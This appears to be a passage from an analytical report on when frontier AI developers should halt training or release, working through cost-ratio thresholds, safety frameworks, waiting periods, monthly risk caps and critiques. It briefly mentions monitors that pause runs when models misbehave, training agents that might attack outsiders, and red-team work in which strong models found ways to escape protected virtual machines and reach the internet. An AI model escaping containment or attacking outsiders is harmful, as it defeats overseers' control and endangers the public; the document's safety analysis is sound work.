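Most of these halts could end when the developer finished its own safety work. The developer with the doubtful weapons test was waiting for information about the hazard, which would change the probability p. OpenAI and Anthropic were mainly building safeguards, which reduce the loss L even if p stays high. Ending a halt when the developer's own work is finished makes its length easier to predict, but leaves the company to judge when that work is good enough.

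### The cost ratio behind a decision

A stated threshold reveals how bad the developer thinks a missed halt is compared with a false one. Rearranging the formula for the halt threshold, q = 1 / (1 + R), gives

R = (1 − q) / q

A developer that halts when the probability of irreversible harm reaches 20% treats a missed halt as 4 times as bad as an unnecessary one, and a developer that halts at 5% treats a missed halt as 19 times as bad.

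Even when a developer states no threshold, its decisions put limits on its cost ratio, meaning how bad it considers a missed halt relative to a false one. If it halts when it thinks the hazard has probability p, the ratio must be at least (1 − p) / p. If it continues, the ratio must be at most that. Suppose OpenAI's staff privately put the chance that Astra was Critical at 20% on 7 August. Pausing some of the work then implies a ratio of at least 4 for that work, which rules out very little, since a developer with a ratio of a million would also have paused. A decision to continue is more informative. A company that releases a model it considers 5% likely to be hazardous, after allowing for safeguards, is acting as if a missed halt were no more than 19 times as bad as a false one.

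Such a company may believe that the disaster would be terrible but that halting would do little to prevent it. A threshold of 5% means that eL, the harm a halt would prevent, is 20 times the cost of the halt. If the full harm is 1,000 times that cost, the company must think a halt would prevent only 2% of it. A board member or regulator can then ask why. Outsiders cannot do this calculation without the company's probability, and none of the announcements in the table gives that probability.

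### What the written rules promise

Developers also publish their conditions for halting in safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists separate clauses on halting deployment and halting development. Both apply if a dangerous ability appears before the company has the right safeguards.

Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew its means of controlling them. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the new policy, a company with a significant lead should delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has that lead. Anthropic reasoned that a pause by one careful developer could leave the world less safe if the others continued without strong safeguards.

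In terms of the threshold formula, Anthropic was arguing that halt effectiveness is low when the company has no lead over its rivals. This is plausible if a rival's model would cause the same harm anyway. It is much less convincing if the company's own agents might attack outsiders during training, because a halt prevents that whatever rivals do. The two hazards therefore call for different thresholds, but a single clause about leads covers both.

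*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who would make the final decision.

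Those scores measure written commitments, and a company may act better or worse than it writes. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it needed a broader approach than its existing framework, so its training pause was based more on judgment than on any clause. The law may also discourage clear promises, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and a violation is hard to prove if the company promised only to consider a pause.

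OpenAI moved towards a stricter rule on 28 September 2026, when it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is harder to predict than an aircraft's or a reactor's.

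This rule makes halting the default. It suits a developer whose prior probability of a hazard is above its halt threshold, and which therefore needs evidence of safety before proceeding. If the prior is well below the threshold, the same rule would stop a great deal of harmless work. OpenAI has, in effect, decided that the prior for frontier training is now above the threshold.

The September guidelines also recommended a monitoring system that catches as many misbehaving models as possible and automatically pauses a run after a serious alert. They covered only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. By 18 November, OpenAI had also begun requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The reviewers still decide what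 counts as passing, and OpenAI has not published a probability threshold.

### Waiting periods

Under Amodei's 14-day rule, a developer must wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, whatever the tests show, except for safety research. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend the period. Under the AI Futures Project's stricter version, companies could use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

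A fixed wait is easier to write into law than a threshold because nobody has to estimate the probability of a hazard. But it may last too long for a harmless model and end too early for a dangerous one. A shorter wait isn't necessarily easier to justify. If halving the wait halves both its cost and the harm it prevents, the threshold c / (eL) stays the same. A short wait has a lower threshold only if staff learn most of what they need in the first days, which may be true of testing a finished model but probably isn't true of solving an alignment problem.

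Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a future in which six more generations of Claude lead to extremely capable AI. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 84 days, and waiting 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months. Both totals are upper limits because staff and older models can keep working on the next generation during each wait.

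### Why a monthly cap is not a halt threshold

The AI Futures Project also suggests, as an example, that a government could limit each company's existential risk, the chance that it causes human extinction or a permanent loss of control, to 1% a month. The figure comes from the scenario in which regulation cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. Spread evenly over three companies and 18 months, a 40% chance is about 0.95% per company per month. The group would allow less risk at the start and more in the later, more dangerous months.

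The formula (1 − q) / q does not apply to this 1%, because the formula is for a threshold on a single decision and the 1% is a cap that allows the risk again every month. The total risk depends on how long the companies use their full allowance. Applying the formula would give a ratio of 99, which would treat extinction as only 99 times as bad as a needless halt.

| Three companies at 1% a month for | Combined chance of catastrophe |
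|---|---|
| 12 months | 30% |
| 18 months | 42% |
| 30 months | 60% |
| 60 months | 84% |

Slowing development also lengthens the time over which the companies run the risk. If that time grew from 18 to 30 months, as in Gan's model, a 1% monthly cap would allow a 60% chance of catastrophe instead of the intended 40%. Keeping the chance at 40% would require a cap of about 0.57%. A regulator could avoid this problem by capping each company's total risk over the whole period as well as its monthly risk.

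A cap also restricts a company that has halted training. If its current model alone exceeds the limit, the company must withdraw the model or make it safer. The AI Futures Project sees this as an advantage over rules that only slow research.

A cap this high is hard to justify by the benefits of progress. At the earlier valuation of $80 quadrillion for everyone's lives, a 1% risk is an expected loss of $800 trillion per company per month, several times what the world produces in a year. The group itself calls the level "enormously high". It chose the figure because it doubted that the United States could get the risk much lower alone without letting China overtake, which is a judgment about how effective a halt would be.

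### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

The group compares its cap with American aviation rules, under which the chance of a catastrophic failure condition must be below one in a billion per flight hour. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one chance in 10,000 per reactor per year for severe core damage. The next table converts all three to monthly probabilities, assuming that an airliner flies 300 hours a month.

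| Event | Highest chance per month |
|---|---|
| One type of catastrophic failure on one airliner | 0.00003% |
| Severe core damage at one reactor | 0.0008% |
| Existential catastrophe caused by one AI company | 1% |

The AI figure is about 1,200 times the nuclear one and 33,000 times the aviation one, even though the event is far worse. Aircraft engineers can estimate very small probabilities because they have failure records for parts and can build in backups. An AI developer would have no comparable evidence for a claimed risk of one in a billion, so copying the number would achieve little. Aviation's requirement that manufacturers demonstrate safety before the first passenger flight is easier to copy, and OpenAI's safety cases are an attempt to do so.

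In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish a risk threshold, which limits the chance of a given harm, from a capability threshold, which names an ability that is too dangerous without safeguards. They consider risk thresholds better justified but harder to check, given the poor evidence. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

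Suppose a company will accept at most a 0.1% chance that its model leads to an attack with a weapon of mass destruction, and that a model with the dangerous capability has a 2% chance of leading to one. The company should act when the probability that its model has the capability reaches 0.1% / 2%, or 5%. If it waited until that probability reached 50%, it would be accepting a 1% chance of an attack, ten times its own limit. Stelling and colleagues gave companies low scores for defining acceptable risk, which suggests that most have chosen capability thresholds without doing this calculation.

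### Too weak, or unnecessary?

Häggström had compared the race for superintelligence to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September proposal to slowing down to 50. After the 14-day rule he corrected the 50 to 85, and he wants the race to stop altogether. Thezvi's criticism is narrower. Amodei promised to stop if he ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but Thezvi objects that he gives no reason to think Anthropic would find this out in time. That is a fair criticism of any unwritten threshold, because a company under commercial pressure can keep raising the amount of evidence it wants.

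Other critics doubt that the delay hurt Anthropic. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or can check when pre-training starts. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it would delay a new base model by more than a month, and it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The same article cites an earlier decision that hurt Anthropic more. Amodei wrote in October that the company had kept Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. Outside evaluators working inside the company could confirm the dates of a halt if they see enough, but Thezvi believes that the companies have not given them the full access they promised.

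People who find the caution excessive have mostly attacked Amodei's proposed law. Freedom Bunker quotes the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, who argues that the plan depends on regulators whom nobody has made trustworthy, and that rules only large companies can afford to follow will protect those companies from competition. His argument doesn't apply to voluntary halts. Others noted that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Google's pace weakens the case for a halt meant to keep an ability out of circulation, but it matters less for a delay meant to prevent theft of Anthropic's weights.

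If no accident follows Anthropic's delay, that won't settle the argument over it. Suppose a hazard has a 10% chance of being real, a real one would cause an accident half the time, and a halt prevents 80% of those accidents. An uneventful period after a halt would lower the probability that the hazard is real only to 9.1%, because an accident would have been unlikely even if it were. Without a halt, an uneventful period would lower it to 5.3%.

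What developers find during a halt is better evidence of whether it was needed. Within weeks, OpenAI found signs that its doubt about Astra was justified. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reports that OpenAI used its strongest models to attack its new containment and found ways to escape from protected virtual machines and new routes to the internet. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but that number doesn't show whether any of them would have let a thief reach the weights.
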